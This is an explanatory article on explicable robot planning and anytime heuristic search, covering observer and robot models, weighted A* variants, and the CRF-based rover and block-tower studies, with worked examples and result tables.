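# Anytime planning for human-explicable plans and the trade-off with optimality

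## Planning with two models: the robot's and the observer's

Explicable planning is a branch of automated planning, the field of artificial intelligence in which a program finds a sequence of actions to reach a goal. An ordinary planner looks for the most efficient sequence. An explicable planner also considers how the sequence will look to a person watching the robot, because the most efficient plan is sometimes one that person would not expect. Much of the research comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which began working on the subject in the mid-2010s. Plans that look sensible tend to be less efficient for the robot, and finding them takes extra search. Some of the methods are therefore anytime algorithms, which find a plan early and improve it for as long as they run.

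### States, actions and search

Classical planning, the plainest form of the subject, assumes that only the robot changes the world and that every action has one certain outcome. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, give the standard definition. A state is the set of facts that hold at some moment, such as "the robot is under the lamp" and "the lamp is on". An action has preconditions (facts that must hold, or must not hold, before the robot can perform it), effects (facts that it adds and facts that it deletes) and a cost, which might stand for time, energy or wear. Performing action a in state s produces the state

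s′ = (s \ delete(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. The goal is also a set of facts. They must hold at the end, and every other fact may turn out either way. A plan π is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds, and its cost is the sum

c(π) = c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ).

An optimal plan is one that no other plan undercuts.

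A planner builds plans one action at a time because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, making it impractical to list them all and pick the optimal one. It keeps the partial plans it has not yet extended in an open list. At each step, it removes one, extends it with every action whose preconditions hold at that point, and adds the resulting partial plans to the list. It keeps the states it has already extended in a closed list.

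The search uses a heuristic, an estimate of how promising each partial plan is, to choose which one to extend next. In A*, the best-known search of this kind, the heuristic h estimates the remaining cost. A* always takes the candidate with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the cost so far (Cohen, Kress and colleagues, 2026, *Two Communities, One Problem*). If h never overestimates, it is admissible, and the first complete plan that A* takes off the open list is optimal. A greedy search uses only h.

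When two routes reach the same state, A* also keeps only the lower-cost one, which saves a lot of work. On 480 scheduling problems, Cohen and colleagues found that A* with some additional pruning rules proved a schedule optimal for every problem, while a best-first search that does not merge duplicate states did so for 445. Discarding the higher-cost route is harmless if only cost matters. But an observer watches the route as well as the result, and the discarded route may have looked more sensible.

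An example from *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) shows how this kind of search can go wrong. A robot has to darken a room that is too bright. It can lower the blinds, switch off the light or break the bulb. Suppose that the robot is under the lamp and its wheels are faulty, so moving has a high cost. With costs invented for illustration, going to the window costs 8 and lowering the blinds 1; going to the switch costs 5 and pressing it 1; reaching up and breaking the bulb costs 2.

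A* expands the starting state and puts three partial plans on the open list. If h is 1 where one action remains and 0 where the room is already dark, the trip to the window has f = 8 + 1 = 9, the trip to the switch has f = 5 + 1 = 6, and breaking the bulb has f = 2 + 0 = 2. The search selects the plan that breaks the bulb, finds that the goal holds, and stops without exploring the other two further. It has worked correctly and the plan is optimal, because the goal was a dark room and did not require an intact bulb.

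### What the observer believes about the robot

A person in the room would still be startled, because they do not know about the wheels and would count a smashed bulb as a serious loss. Zhang and colleagues trace the surprise to the existence of two models. The robot's model is its own description of its actions, with their conditions, effects and costs. The observer's model is what the person believes these to be. The same three plans rank differently under the two models (the costs are again invented).

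| Plan | Cost in the robot's model | Cost in the observer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the window, lower the blinds | 8 + 1 = 9 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Go to the switch, switch off the light | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Break the bulb | 2 | 20 |

An expected plan is one the observer thinks the robot will follow. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, take the expected plans to be the optimal plans in the observer's model, and most later work does the same. The table has two expected plans, the blinds and the switch.

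The two models can differ even when the robot is undamaged. Kulkarni and colleagues describe an autonomous car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. Its sensing and steering are good enough to make those moves optimal, but a passenger who assumes the car has a human driver's abilities may find them reckless. The models can also start out the same and later diverge. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of urban search and rescue, where the robot's better sensors pick up information that its human partner does not have.

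The observer's model describes the robot as the person sees it. It is easily confused with a model of the observer, which describes what the person can do and intends to do. Robots that work around people often carry a model of the observer so that they can keep out of the way or help. To use the observer's model, the robot's program has to represent what the person believes about the robot, which Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, call a second-order theory of mind, a term from psychology. That belief is hidden, so in practice the planner works with an estimate of it.

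The estimate is less reliable for tasks than for movements. When a robot arm reaches for a cup, a designer can reasonably assume that people expect a fairly direct path. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explicability?* that no comparable default exists for the order in which a robot should clear a kitchen. They add that almost all the related work assumed perfectly rational observers. Calling the optimal plans in the observer's model "expected" makes the same assumption, because it supposes that the person has worked out the best plan before the robot moves. That is plausible when the choice is between three ways of darkening a room, but much less so for a plan of forty steps.

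### Explicability, legibility and predictability

Explicability is how closely a plan matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) records a strict yes-or-no definition, in which a plan is explicable if it is one of the expected plans. Chakraborti and colleagues treat explicability as a matter of degree, on the grounds that the observer's model is usually unknown and an exact match is hard to guarantee. The graded definition allows a search to improve a plan's explicability step by step.

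Legibility is how clearly the robot's behaviour reveals its goal to an observer who has several possible goals in mind. Predictability is how well the observer can tell from the steps so far which steps will come next.

Explicable behavior is not always predictable. Lowering the blinds and switching off the light are both explicable, but before the robot moves, the person cannot know which it will do. A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. Chakraborti and colleagues show a robot on a grid that takes a detour because its protruding arm might hit a wall. The observer, who has not thought about the arm, finds the detour odd, but once the robot has started it, there is only one way to finish.

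Legibility can conflict with explicability too. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, show a robot hand reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. People expect a direct reach, but for a while it could be heading for either object. A reach that curves away from the wrong object reveals the goal early but looks less natural.

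Dragan and Srinivasa call the direct reach "predictable", meaning that it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect. Planning researchers call nearly the same property "explicable". *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) defines predictability in the same way as Dragan and Srinivasa, so the older usage continues in robotics. A result about "predictable" motion may therefore bear on explicability, depending on how the writer uses the word.

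### Putting a price on the unexpected

Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into an objective that a planner can minimise:

minimise over π:  cost(π) + α · distance(π, π_E)

Here π is any plan the robot can carry out, and cost(π) is its cost in the robot's model. The expected plan π_E comes from the observer's model. If there are several expected plans, Sreedharan and colleagues use the nearest. The distance measures how much π and π_E differ. The designer chooses the weight α, which sets how much extra cost one unit of distance is worth. When α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary optimal plan. As α increases, the planner accepts more cost to bring the plan closer to what the observer expects.

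In the darkened room, suppose the distance is 0 for an expected plan and 1 for breaking the bulb. Breaking the bulb then scores 2 + α, and using the light switch scores 6. The robot breaks the bulb if α is below 4 and uses the switch if α is above 4. It never chooses the blinds, which score 9, because the switch is just as expected and scores lower.

With a distance that runs from 0 to 1, α also has a neat interpretation as a ceiling. Write π* for the optimal plan and π̂ for the plan that minimises the weighted sum. By definition

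cost(π̂) + α · distance(π̂, π_E) ≤ cost(π*) + α · distance(π*, π_E),

and rearranging gives

cost(π̂) − cost(π*) ≤ α · [distance(π*, π_E) − distance(π̂, π_E)] ≤ α.

The robot never pays more than α above the lowest possible cost, provided that the search really does find the minimum.

The robot's choice also depends on how distance is scaled. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) measures distance by cost in the observer's model, where breaking the bulb is 20 − 2 = 18 away from an expected plan. The robot now chooses the switch once α exceeds 4/18, or about 0.22. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) takes the exponential of that gap, which puts breaking the bulb at about 66 million and an expected plan at 1, and makes the distance infinite for any plan that would not work in the observer's model. With a weight of 1, the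 robot therefore breaks the bulb on the first scale but not on the other two, so a value of α means little without the distance measure used with it. Other drawbacks of weighted sums led some later researchers to cap the lost performance directly.

The planner needs the robot's own model even if the designer has a good copy of the observer's. Planning with the observer's model alone would produce exactly the plans people expect, but Kulkarni and colleagues argue that the robot may be unable to carry them out, or may be able to do so only at a prohibitive cost. They therefore treat the observer's model as at best "a guide, and not an oracle". For example, if the robot's wheels have failed completely, it cannot darken the room in either of the expected ways, whatever the value of α.

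Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot waiter that carries food from the kitchen to two booths. The customers expect it to pass between the tables, but it cannot and has to go around them. No feasible plan matches their expectation, so something other than the plan would have to change to remove the mismatch. The restaurant could put up two barriers so that the customers would expect the longer route too, though whether that is worthwhile depends on what the barriers cost and how much harm the odd-looking route does. The robot could also explain itself. Otherwise, the planner can only look for the feasible plan that differs least from the expected one at a tolerable cost, and it needs both models to do this.

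The formula leaves most of the practical details open, and researchers have filled them in quite differently. Some measure explicability by writing down an observer's model and computing distances from it, while others have people judge plans and train a predictor on the answers. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd will closely fit the one person watching. Methods can also use the measure differently in the search, and ranking a handful of finished plans is a much weaker use than guiding the search from the first action. A method also needs a weight, a fixed budget or a guarantee to limit the loss in plan quality, because a robot could otherwise become very easy to understand but not very useful.

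## Anytime A*: a better plan the longer the search runs

A* returns nothing until it has a plan that it can guarantee to be optimal. On a large problem, the robot may have to act before then, and a decent plan after one second can be more useful than the best plan after ten minutes. Anytime algorithms address this by producing a usable plan early. Dean and Boddy coined the term in 1988, according to *Rectangle Search* (Lemons, Ruml and colleagues, 2023). Russell and Zilberstein later distinguished interruptible algorithms, which can be stopped without warning, from contract algorithms, which must be given the deadline in advance. The searches described here are interruptible. They were designed only to lower plan cost and were later adopted in planners that account for explicability.

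### Giving the heuristic more weight

A* orders its open list by f = g + h. With an admissible h, a partial plan's f never exceeds the cost of the best complete plan that extends it. So when a complete plan reaches the front of the open list, no other entry can lead to a cheaper one. Reaching that point takes a long time because A* has to extend every partial plan whose f is below the optimal cost. Hansen and Zhou (2007) point out in *Anytime Heuristic Search* that most of the effort goes into telling near-optimal plans apart.

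Weighted A*, which Pohl introduced in 1970, orders the open list by

f′ = g + w·h, with w > 1.

The weight w makes partial plans with a long way to go look worse, so the search presses on towards a goal instead of going back to compare alternatives. It usually finishes much sooner, and its plan costs at most w times the optimum. To see why, write C* for the optimal cost. Until the search ends, the open list holds some state n that lies on an optimal route and that the search has reached at the lowest possible cost. Since h is admissible, g(n) + h(n) ≤ C*, and therefore

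f′(n) = g(n) + w·h(n) ≤ w·(g(n) + h(n)) ≤ w·C*.

A complete plan has h = 0, so its f′ is its cost. If the search picks that plan ahead of n, the plan's cost is at most w·C*.

Thomas, Wissow and colleagues note in *Bounded-Suboptimal Beam Search*, a 2026 workshop paper, that weighted A* generally finds plans much closer to optimal than its bound guarantees. They also note that a larger w sometimes slows the search, particularly when h poorly predicts the number of steps left.

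### Three changes that make the search anytime

Weighted A* stops at its first plan. Hansen and Zhou saw no reason why it should, and they turned it into an anytime algorithm with three changes:

1. An inadmissible estimate, here f′, decides which partial plan to extend next.
2. The search continues after it finds a plan, and keeps the best one so far as the incumbent.
3. The admissible f = g + h decides what to discard. If a partial plan's f is equal to or above the incumbent's cost, no continuation of it can be an improvement.

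The resulting algorithm is called Anytime WA*. It also checks whether a state is a goal as soon as it generates the state, whereas A* waits until it is about to expand it, so a new incumbent is available slightly earlier.

To illustrate the two estimates, suppose a robot can go from the start S to A at a cost of 6 and then to the goal at a cost of 4, or to B at a cost of 2 and then to the goal at a cost of 6. The heuristic gives h(A) = 1 and h(B) = 4, both underestimates. With w = 2, extending S puts two partial plans on the open list.

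| Partial plan | g | h | f = g + h | f′ = g + 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| S to B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The search extends A, which has the lower f′, and reaches the goal at a cost of 6 + 4 = 10. This plan is the first incumbent, and the robot could set off with it. Only B is left on the open list. Its f is 6, so any plan through B costs at least 6, and the incumbent is at most 10 − 6 = 4 above the optimum. Because 6 is less than 10, B might lead to a better plan, so the search extends it. That gives a plan of cost 2 + 6 = 8, which becomes the incumbent. The open list is now empty, so the error bound is 0 and this plan is optimal.

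Hansen and Zhou prove that this always happens if the search runs long enough. Suppose the search stopped with an incumbent that cost more than C*. It would then have missed every optimal route, so one of those routes would contain a state n that the search had reached at the lowest possible cost but never extended. The search leaves n unextended only if g(n) + h(n) is at least the incumbent's cost at the time. The incumbent's cost never rises, so g(n) + h(n) would also be at least the final incumbent's cost, and hence more than C*. But h is admissible, so g(n) + h(n) ≤ C*, which is a contradiction. The search eventually stops if each state offers finitely many actions and every action costs at least some fixed positive amount, because then only finitely many states have a low enough cost to be extended.

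Long before that, the user can judge from the error bound how good the current plan is. The incumbent's cost is an upper bound on C*, and the lowest f on the open list is a lower bound, since any better plan must extend a partial plan on that list. The upper bound drops each time the search finds a better plan, and the lower bound rises each time the search has extended every partial plan with the lowest f. When the two bounds are equal, the incumbent is optimal.

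Dividing the upper bound by the lower bound gives a tighter guarantee than the weight does. In the example, the weight alone guarantees a first plan within a factor of 2 of the optimum, whereas the bounds guarantee a factor of 10/6, or about 1.67. The true factor is 10/8 = 1.25, which the search cannot compute until it has examined B.

Proving optimality this way takes more extensions than A* needs. Because of the weight, the search extends some states that A* would never extend, and it can also reach a state by a worse route first. If it later finds a better route, it has to put the state back on the open list and extend it again to update the states beyond it.

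### Tests on puzzles, planning and protein alignment

In Hansen and Zhou's experiments, this extra work was usually small. They ran Anytime WA* on every starting position of the Eight Puzzle, a 3-by-3 sliding-tile puzzle. Of the three weights they compared, 1.3 gave the best results overall and needed only slightly more extensions than A* to prove a solution optimal. With weights of 1.3 and 1.5, the search stored fewer states than A* because it never added a state to the open list if the incumbent had already ruled it out.

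The saving was much larger on eight problems from the international planning competitions. With w = 2, Anytime WA* extended at most about 1% more states than A*, but it stored fewer on every problem. On Depots-7, a problem about moving crates, the number of stored states fell from 21.0 million to 7.8 million. The table gives the time each method took to find an optimal plan and prove it optimal. The last three columns show how much of the search, counted in extensions, was complete when Anytime WA* found that plan.

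| Problem | A*, seconds | Anytime WA* (w = 2), seconds | Optimal plan found, w = 2 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks-8 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Logistics-6 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 11.0% |
| Satellite-6 | 151.5 | 138.8 | 14.3% | 8.9% | 13.2% |
| Freecell-3 | 170.0 | 146.2 | 1.7% | none | none |
| Psr-46 | 343.2 | 348.0 | 69.0% | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| Depots-7 | 367.8 | 249.1 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
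| Driverlog-11 | 407.0 | 281.6 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 18.0% |
| Elevator-12 | 560.6 | 569.7 | 98.6% | 76.0% | 21.4% |

On most of these problems, the search found the best plan almost at once and spent the rest of its time proving that no better plan existed. On Psr-46 and Elevator-12, however, the search with w = 2 found no plan until late. Larger weights helped on those two problems, but on Freecell-3, a card game, the search with a weight of 5 ran out of memory before it found any plan. Hansen and Zhou concluded that some trial and error in choosing the weight is unavoidable.

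Their third test was aligning protein sequences, which biologists can treat as a search for the shortest path through a grid with one dimension per sequence. With five sequences, each state has 31 successors, and the open list soon fills the memory. The best weight was only 100/99, but the heuristic values run up to about 50,000, so an extra 1% can shift a partial plan's f′ by about 500. Anytime WA* ran more than seven times faster than one memory-saving version of A* and about as fast as another, which stored 36% more states than Anytime WA* did. It found the optimal alignment after 10% of the running time and used the other 90% to prove that the alignment was optimal.

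### ARA*: lowering the weight in stages

Hansen and Zhou kept the weight fixed throughout the search. Anytime Repairing A* (*ARA\**; Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, 2003) lowers it in stages. It first runs weighted A* with a large weight and reports the plan. Then it reduces the weight, reorders the open list and continues the search, reusing the earlier work. Each stage guarantees a plan within a factor w of the optimum, where w is the current weight, so the last stage, with w = 1, gives an optimal plan.

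ARA* also limits repeated work. Within a stage, it expands each state at most once. If it later finds a better route to that state, it puts the state on a separate list for the next stage. The guarantee for each stage still holds despite this delay. In tests on a simulated robot arm and on route planning for an outdoor rover, Likhachev and colleagues found ARA* significantly more efficient than other anytime searches.

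Hansen and Zhou doubted that this would hold elsewhere. The earlier comparisons had used fixed weights of 3, 10 and 30 for Anytime WA*, all higher than the weights that had worked well in most of Hansen and Zhou's own tests. They ran both algorithms on the eight planning problems, starting each at a weight of 2 and lowering it by 0.1 after every new plan. The two performed similarly on five problems, but ARA* did worse on the other three. ARA* took 317 seconds on Freecell-3 and 568 on Psr-46, while Anytime WA* took 155 and 346. In the Eight Puzzle, with an initial weight of 3 that Anytime WA* kept fixed, ARA* expanded about 4.5 times as many states and took seven times as long.

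In the planning test both algorithms lowered the weight in the same way, so the delay must have caused the difference. While a state is on the separate list, no plan that passes through it can improve. This matters a great deal in a puzzle with few good solutions, but little when many other plans are nearly as good, as is typical for a robot crossing open ground. The delay can also increase the repeated work it is meant to prevent, because the search may have explored many more paths through a state by the time ARA* returns to it. The results for robot motion and puzzles are therefore compatible, and the puzzle results are the greater concern for a task planner.

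Hansen and Zhou suggested that a search could use any inadmissible heuristic to choose the next state and an admissible one to prune. *A-MHA\** (Natarajan, Saleem and colleagues, 2025) builds on ARA* by guiding the search with several inadmissible heuristics at once, while one admissible heuristic keeps the bound valid. On 50 sliding puzzles with 63 tiles, it solved 88% within the time limit, compared with 71% for ARA*, and found its first solutions in about half the time. With 48 tiles, it still solved more puzzles than ARA* but found its first solutions slightly later, partly because it has to keep several open lists in order.

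### The strongest anytime searches in 2025 and 2026

No anytime search performs best on every kind of problem. Rectangle search, which Lemons and colleagues based on beam search, is one strong general method. It keeps a separate open list for each depth (the number of actions in the partial plan). In every round it extends one more partial plan at each depth already reached, then goes one or more levels deeper. Like Anytime WA*, it discards partial plans by comparing f with the incumbent, so with an admissible heuristic its last plan is also optimal.

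Going back to early decisions in every round helps when the heuristic is misleading. Suppose the robot is in a large room and the goal is just outside the far wall, but the only exits are near where the robot started. A best-first search, such as ARA*, explores most of the room before it tries an exit, because the states near the far wall look closer to the goal. Rectangle search keeps trying alternatives near the start and soon finds the way out. If the route leads through a series of rooms, however, going back to early decisions wastes time on rooms the robot has already left.

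Lemons and colleagues compared rectangle search with ARA*, Anytime Explicit Estimation Search (AEES) and another beam search, giving each five minutes per problem. Thayer, Benton and Helmert designed AEES, described in *Better Parameter-Free Anytime Search by Minimizing Time Between Solutions* (2012), to shorten the wait for the next improvement by estimating both the number of remaining actions and their cost. Rectangle search did best on sliding tiles, stacking blocks and the harder versions of a vacuum-cleaning task, while ARA* did best on grid maps and in a platform game. In 2026, Thomas and colleagues still described rectangle search's anytime performance as state of the art.

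The ranking is different in general-purpose planning. In *Base Strategy Still Matters*, Thayer, Lemons and Seipp (2026) ran several searches on a large set of planning benchmarks, with 15 minutes for each task. LAMA, a planner from 2010, found plans for 878 tasks. Triangle search, a close relative of rectangle search, found plans for 576 with one heuristic and 688 with another, and rectangle search found plans for 470 and 486. LAMA used several planning-specific aids that the other two ran without, such as a way of picking out promising actions. LAMA begins with a greedy search and then improves the plan with a series of weighted A* searches whose weights fall towards 1. However, the experiment counted only first plans, so it does not show which method improves a plan fastest.

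Other recent work speeds up the proof. A search often finds its best plan early and spends most of its time raising the lower bound, so working on that bound directly can save time. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (Vu Duc, Le Huu and colleagues, 2026) builds on focal search, which considers only partial plans whose f is within a factor w of the lowest f on the open list and uses a second estimate to choose among them. Focal search can stall because a promising partial plan just outside the limit has to wait until the lowest f rises, and choosing by the second estimate may not raise it. The new version therefore makes the usual choice with probability p, usually 0.7 in the paper, and otherwise extends the partial plan with the lowest f.

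An anytime version found a solution to 189 of 234 medium-sized routing problems, in which a vehicle must visit enough places to cover a quota of customers. The earlier Anytime Focal Search found a solution to 82. On 181 problems, the new version came within 1% of the best cost found by any tested method, compared with 34 for Anytime Focal Search. The comparison included only methods of the same family, so it left out ARA* and rectangle search. The random step can also add work without any benefit. On one pancake-sorting problem, a single-solution version made the same 147 guided extensions as ordinary focal search, plus 30 more that achieved nothing.

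Thomas and colleagues apply a similar idea to rectangle search. Their program uses every other extension on the node with the lowest f and stops once the incumbent is within a chosen factor of the lower bound. On the 15-puzzle, it beat weighted A* except when the factor was very close to 1. They have not yet tried it on other problems.

Some researchers have made the existing algorithms run faster without changing their basic logic. *A Bucket-Based Priority Queue for Bounded-Suboptimal and Anytime A\* Search* (Fereday and Hansen, 2025) describes a way to store the open list that makes each operation faster when the search uses an inadmissible estimate. *Best-First Heuristic Search for Multicore Machines* (Burns, Lemons and colleagues, 2010) reports that dividing the work among eight processor cores produced better solutions sooner than using one.

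Planning for many robots at once often needs a cruder method. *MAPF-LNS*, one of the methods that *AOC-CBS* (2026) reviews, starts with a complete set of routes, removes and replans a few robots' routes, and keeps the result if the total cost falls. Hansen and Zhou note that local searches like this can handle much larger problems but cannot guarantee an optimal solution.

### What the guarantees require

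Anytime WA* can prove its last plan optimal only if the heuristic is a lower bound on the remaining cost. Suppose h(B) in the small example were 9, although the true cost from B to the goal is 6. The search would again find the plan through A first, at a cost of 10. It would then discard B, because f(B) would be 2 + 9 = 11. With the open list empty, the program would report an error of 0 for a plan that costs 2 more than the optimum. An overestimate in f′ alone would not remove the best plan, because f′ only sets the order of the search.

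Costs must also add up along the path. The search can safely discard a partial plan that has already cost 12 when the incumbent costs 10, because further actions can only add to the 12. If a later action could lower the total to 9, the search would discard a better plan. Keeping only the cheapest route to a state depends on the same property, because the remaining actions must cost the same however the robot arrived.

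Plan cost, as classical planning defines it, meets this condition, and planners have good methods for computing admissible heuristics for it. Explicability scores are generally not additive and lack a valid bound, so the proof does not automatically apply to an anytime search for more explicable plans. The search can still use f = g + h to enforce a cost limit, because a partial plan whose f exceeds the limit cannot be completed within it, however sensible the plan might look to an observer.

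## Learning which actions observers can interpret: the rover and block-tower studies

The weighted sum needs a distance between the robot's plan and the expected plan. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the sum, trained a program to predict how people would interpret a plan. They did this instead of computing the distance from an observer's model, because a person's beliefs about a robot are hidden and may not use the same concepts as the robot's model. They first posted the study in 2015 and presented it at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2017.

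### Labelling actions with tasks

The method assumes that people understand behaviour by working out its purpose, an idea Zhang and colleagues took from psychology. Someone watching a robot arm make a series of small movements sees it picking up a cup. The interpretation depends on more than the movements, because people will interpret a robot carrying a knife very differently from one carrying a cup along the same path.

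Researchers therefore begin by listing the tasks that an observer might recognise in a given setting. The observer then labels each action with the task, or tasks, that it seems to serve. If the observer cannot connect an action with any task, it gets no label and counts as inexplicable. The explicability score of a plan π with N actions is

θ(π) = (number of actions with at least one label) / N.

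A score of 1 means that every action made sense. The distance in the weighted sum must fall as plans become more explicable, so a planner can use 1 − θ.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the labelling with a rover on a 3-by-3 grid, with cells numbered 0 to 8 row by row. The rover starts in cell 5. Cells 2 and 4 hold resources, and cell 3 has a storage area. The rover must put a resource into storage and make observations in cells 0 and 6, and the observer can choose from three tasks: collect, store and observe. *Preference Proxies* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2023) gives the whole plan. In the table, the first four labels come from Zhang and colleagues and the rest follow the same reasoning. The last column gives the smallest number of actions still needed to complete the goal, which is 9 at the start.

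| Step | Action | Task it seems to serve | Actions still needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move from 5 to 4 | Collect | 8 |
| 2 | Load the resource in 4 | Collect | 7 |
| 3 | Move from 4 to 1 | Observe | 6 |
| 4 | Move back from 1 to 4 | None | 7 |
| 5 | Move from 4 to 3 | Store | 6 |
| 6 | Move from 3 to 0 | Observe | 5 |
| 7 | Observe in 0 | Observe | 4 |
| 8 | Move from 0 to 3 | Store | 3 |
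| 9 | Unload in 3 | Store | 2 |
| 10 | Move from 3 to 6 | Observe | 1 |
| 11 | Observe in 6 | Observe | 0 |

The score is 3/4 (0.75) after four steps and 10/11 (about 0.91) over the whole plan. The observer labels each action as it happens, without knowing what comes next. Step 3 is a little unexpected, because the loaded rover was right beside the storage area. But cell 1 is on the way to cell 0, so the observer takes the move as the start of an observation. Step 4 undoes the move for no apparent reason. The detour wastes two actions but loses only one label, because the observer does not later remove the label from step 3.

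The observer also guesses which task will come next, and Zhang and colleagues use these guesses to measure predictability. Their score is the share of actions, counting the start as one, for which the observer can name the current task and correctly guesses the next one. Before the rover moves, the observer correctly guesses "collect". At steps 1, 2 and 3 the observer wrongly guesses "store", and at step 4 the observer cannot guess. The score so far is 1/5, much lower than the 3/4 for explicability. Sreedharan and colleagues instead define predictability by how few ways of finishing the plan the observer still considers possible.

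### Predicting the labels and planning with them

A search may examine thousands of partial plans, far more than people can label. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a conditional random field (CRF), a statistical model that assigns labels to the items in a sequence. Let xᵢ stand for what the program knows about action i, and yᵢ for the label. A linear-chain CRF, the simple kind that they use, gives a sequence of labels the probability

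p(y | x) = (1/Z) · Φ(y₀, y₁, x₁) · Φ(y₁, y₂, x₂) · … · Φ(y_{N−1}, y_N, x_N).

Each factor Φ is large if the label suits the action and plausibly follows the label before it. Z scales the results so that the probabilities of all possible label sequences add up to 1. Training adjusts the factors so that the labels in the examples become likely. For a new plan, the program picks the most probable labels and counts the actions that have a label.

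Each xᵢ consists of the action's description and the facts that hold after it. For step 1 of the rover's plan, these are a "navigate" action, the rover in cell 4, resources in cells 2 and 4, and storage in cell 3. The 2015 version also suggests using the smoothness of the robot's motion and its distance from the person, but the rover experiments did not use them.

A linear-chain CRF directly links each label only to the previous label and the current facts. Step 4 is odd because the rover was in cell 4 just before step 3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their model does not directly capture such back-and-forth movement, and they expected more general CRFs to do better.

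The simplest way to use the trained CRF is to generate a set of plans within a cost limit, label them all and choose the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues' planner, FF-EXPD, instead uses the CRF during the search. It modifies FastForward (FF), a planner that Hoffmann and Nebel published in 2001.

A partial plan is hard to score because most of its actions are still missing. FF-EXPD fills them in with a relaxed plan, in which facts stay true even after an action deletes them. In a relaxed plan, a rover that has been in cell 3 still counts as being there after it moves to cell 0, so it can go from cell 3 to cell 6 without first driving back. This shortens the rover's best plan from 9 actions to 8. Relaxed plans are quick to compute, but the robot may not be able to carry them out.

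FF-EXPD repeats the following steps:

1. It takes a state from the open list. If the goal holds there, it returns the plan and stops.
2. It extends the partial plan with every possible action.
3. It completes each extended plan with a relaxed plan, and the CRF labels the whole sequence. For the relaxed part, the CRF has only the action descriptions to go on, because the states may be wrong.
4. It combines the predicted scores with the estimated remaining cost into one value, h.
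5. If the lowest new h is better than any found so far, it keeps only that partial plan and clears the rest of the open list. Otherwise, it adds all the new partial plans to the list.

Clearing the list makes the search fast but discards alternatives that might have led to a better plan. FF-EXPD also stops at its first complete plan, so it is not an anytime algorithm. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to combine the scores with the cost, and FF-EXPD does not guarantee a plan that minimises the weighted sum of scores and cost.

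They considered whether a planner could raise the score by padding a plan with extra actions. They thought this unlikely, because people judge an action by its context and would not find a pointless one explicable. However, a score based on the share of explicable actions can still mislead a search.

### The rover simulation

The first tests used a rover on a 4-by-4 grid with one to three resources, storage areas and observation sites. Besides its known goal, the rover had to visit some hidden locations, which made its route look erratic. A program labelled the plans by a fixed rule, with no human participants. An action gets no label if it doesn't reduce the number of actions the rover still needs to reach its known goal. Step 4 in the table gets no label for this reason, because the number rises from 6 to 7. An action also gets no label if two tasks explain it equally well.

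In this simulation, the robot surprises the observer because it has errands the observer does not know about. In the darkened room, the observer knew all of the robot's goals but was wrong about its wheels. Good results with hidden errands may not hold when the observer is mistaken about a robot's abilities or the costs of its actions.

Zhang and colleagues trained the CRF on 1,000 plans with one to three hidden locations and tested it on 100 plans with up to six. The predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones, so the prediction for a plan with a true score of 0.6 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The error hardly grew with the number of hidden locations, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that the method works even when the two models differ a lot. An error of this size makes it hard to rank two similar plans, but it matters less when one plan is very odd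 and the other is sensible.

The plan-selection test fits this reading. For each of 50 goals, a CRF trained on 1,900 plans chose among 20 candidates. With at most one hidden location, its choices were about as explicable as random ones. With more hidden locations, they were clearly more explicable, mostly at a significance level of 0.001. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and the candidates had different hidden locations to visit. The program could do well by picking the plan with the least conspicuous visits, whereas a real robot usually has to visit the locations it has been assigned.

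FF-EXPD had to build a plan for a fixed set of errands. Zhang and colleagues ran six trials of 100 problems each, with up to six hidden locations, and kept only problems where the ordinary FF planner's plan had a predicted explicability below 0.85. When FF-EXPD used only the explicability score, its plans were significantly more explicable than FF's in every trial. When it used only the predictability score, both explicability and predictability improved significantly. The table gives the average number of actions per plan in the runs that used predictability. All the rover's actions cost the same, so a plan's length is also its cost.

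| Trial | FF | FF-EXPD | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 11.6% |
| Average | 23.1 | 24.6 | 6.5% |

Zhang and colleagues put the increase at about 10%, but their figures average about 6.5%. They give no plan lengths for the runs that used explicability, so the increase from explicability alone is unknown. FF does not guarantee optimal plans, so FF-EXPD's plans may be further from optimal than the table suggests.

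### The block-tower study

The second set of tests involved a physical robot and human observers. The robot had to build a tower from blocks on a table. Some blocks were heavy, and picking them up had a higher cost. They looked the same as the light ones, but the robot could tell them apart by their markers. In one problem, the optimal plan for a three-block tower left the heavy block in place and put two light blocks on top of it. The explicable plan moved the heavy block, so it had a higher cost, but it took fewer actions. To an observer who thought all the blocks weighed the same, the optimal plan looked needlessly long.

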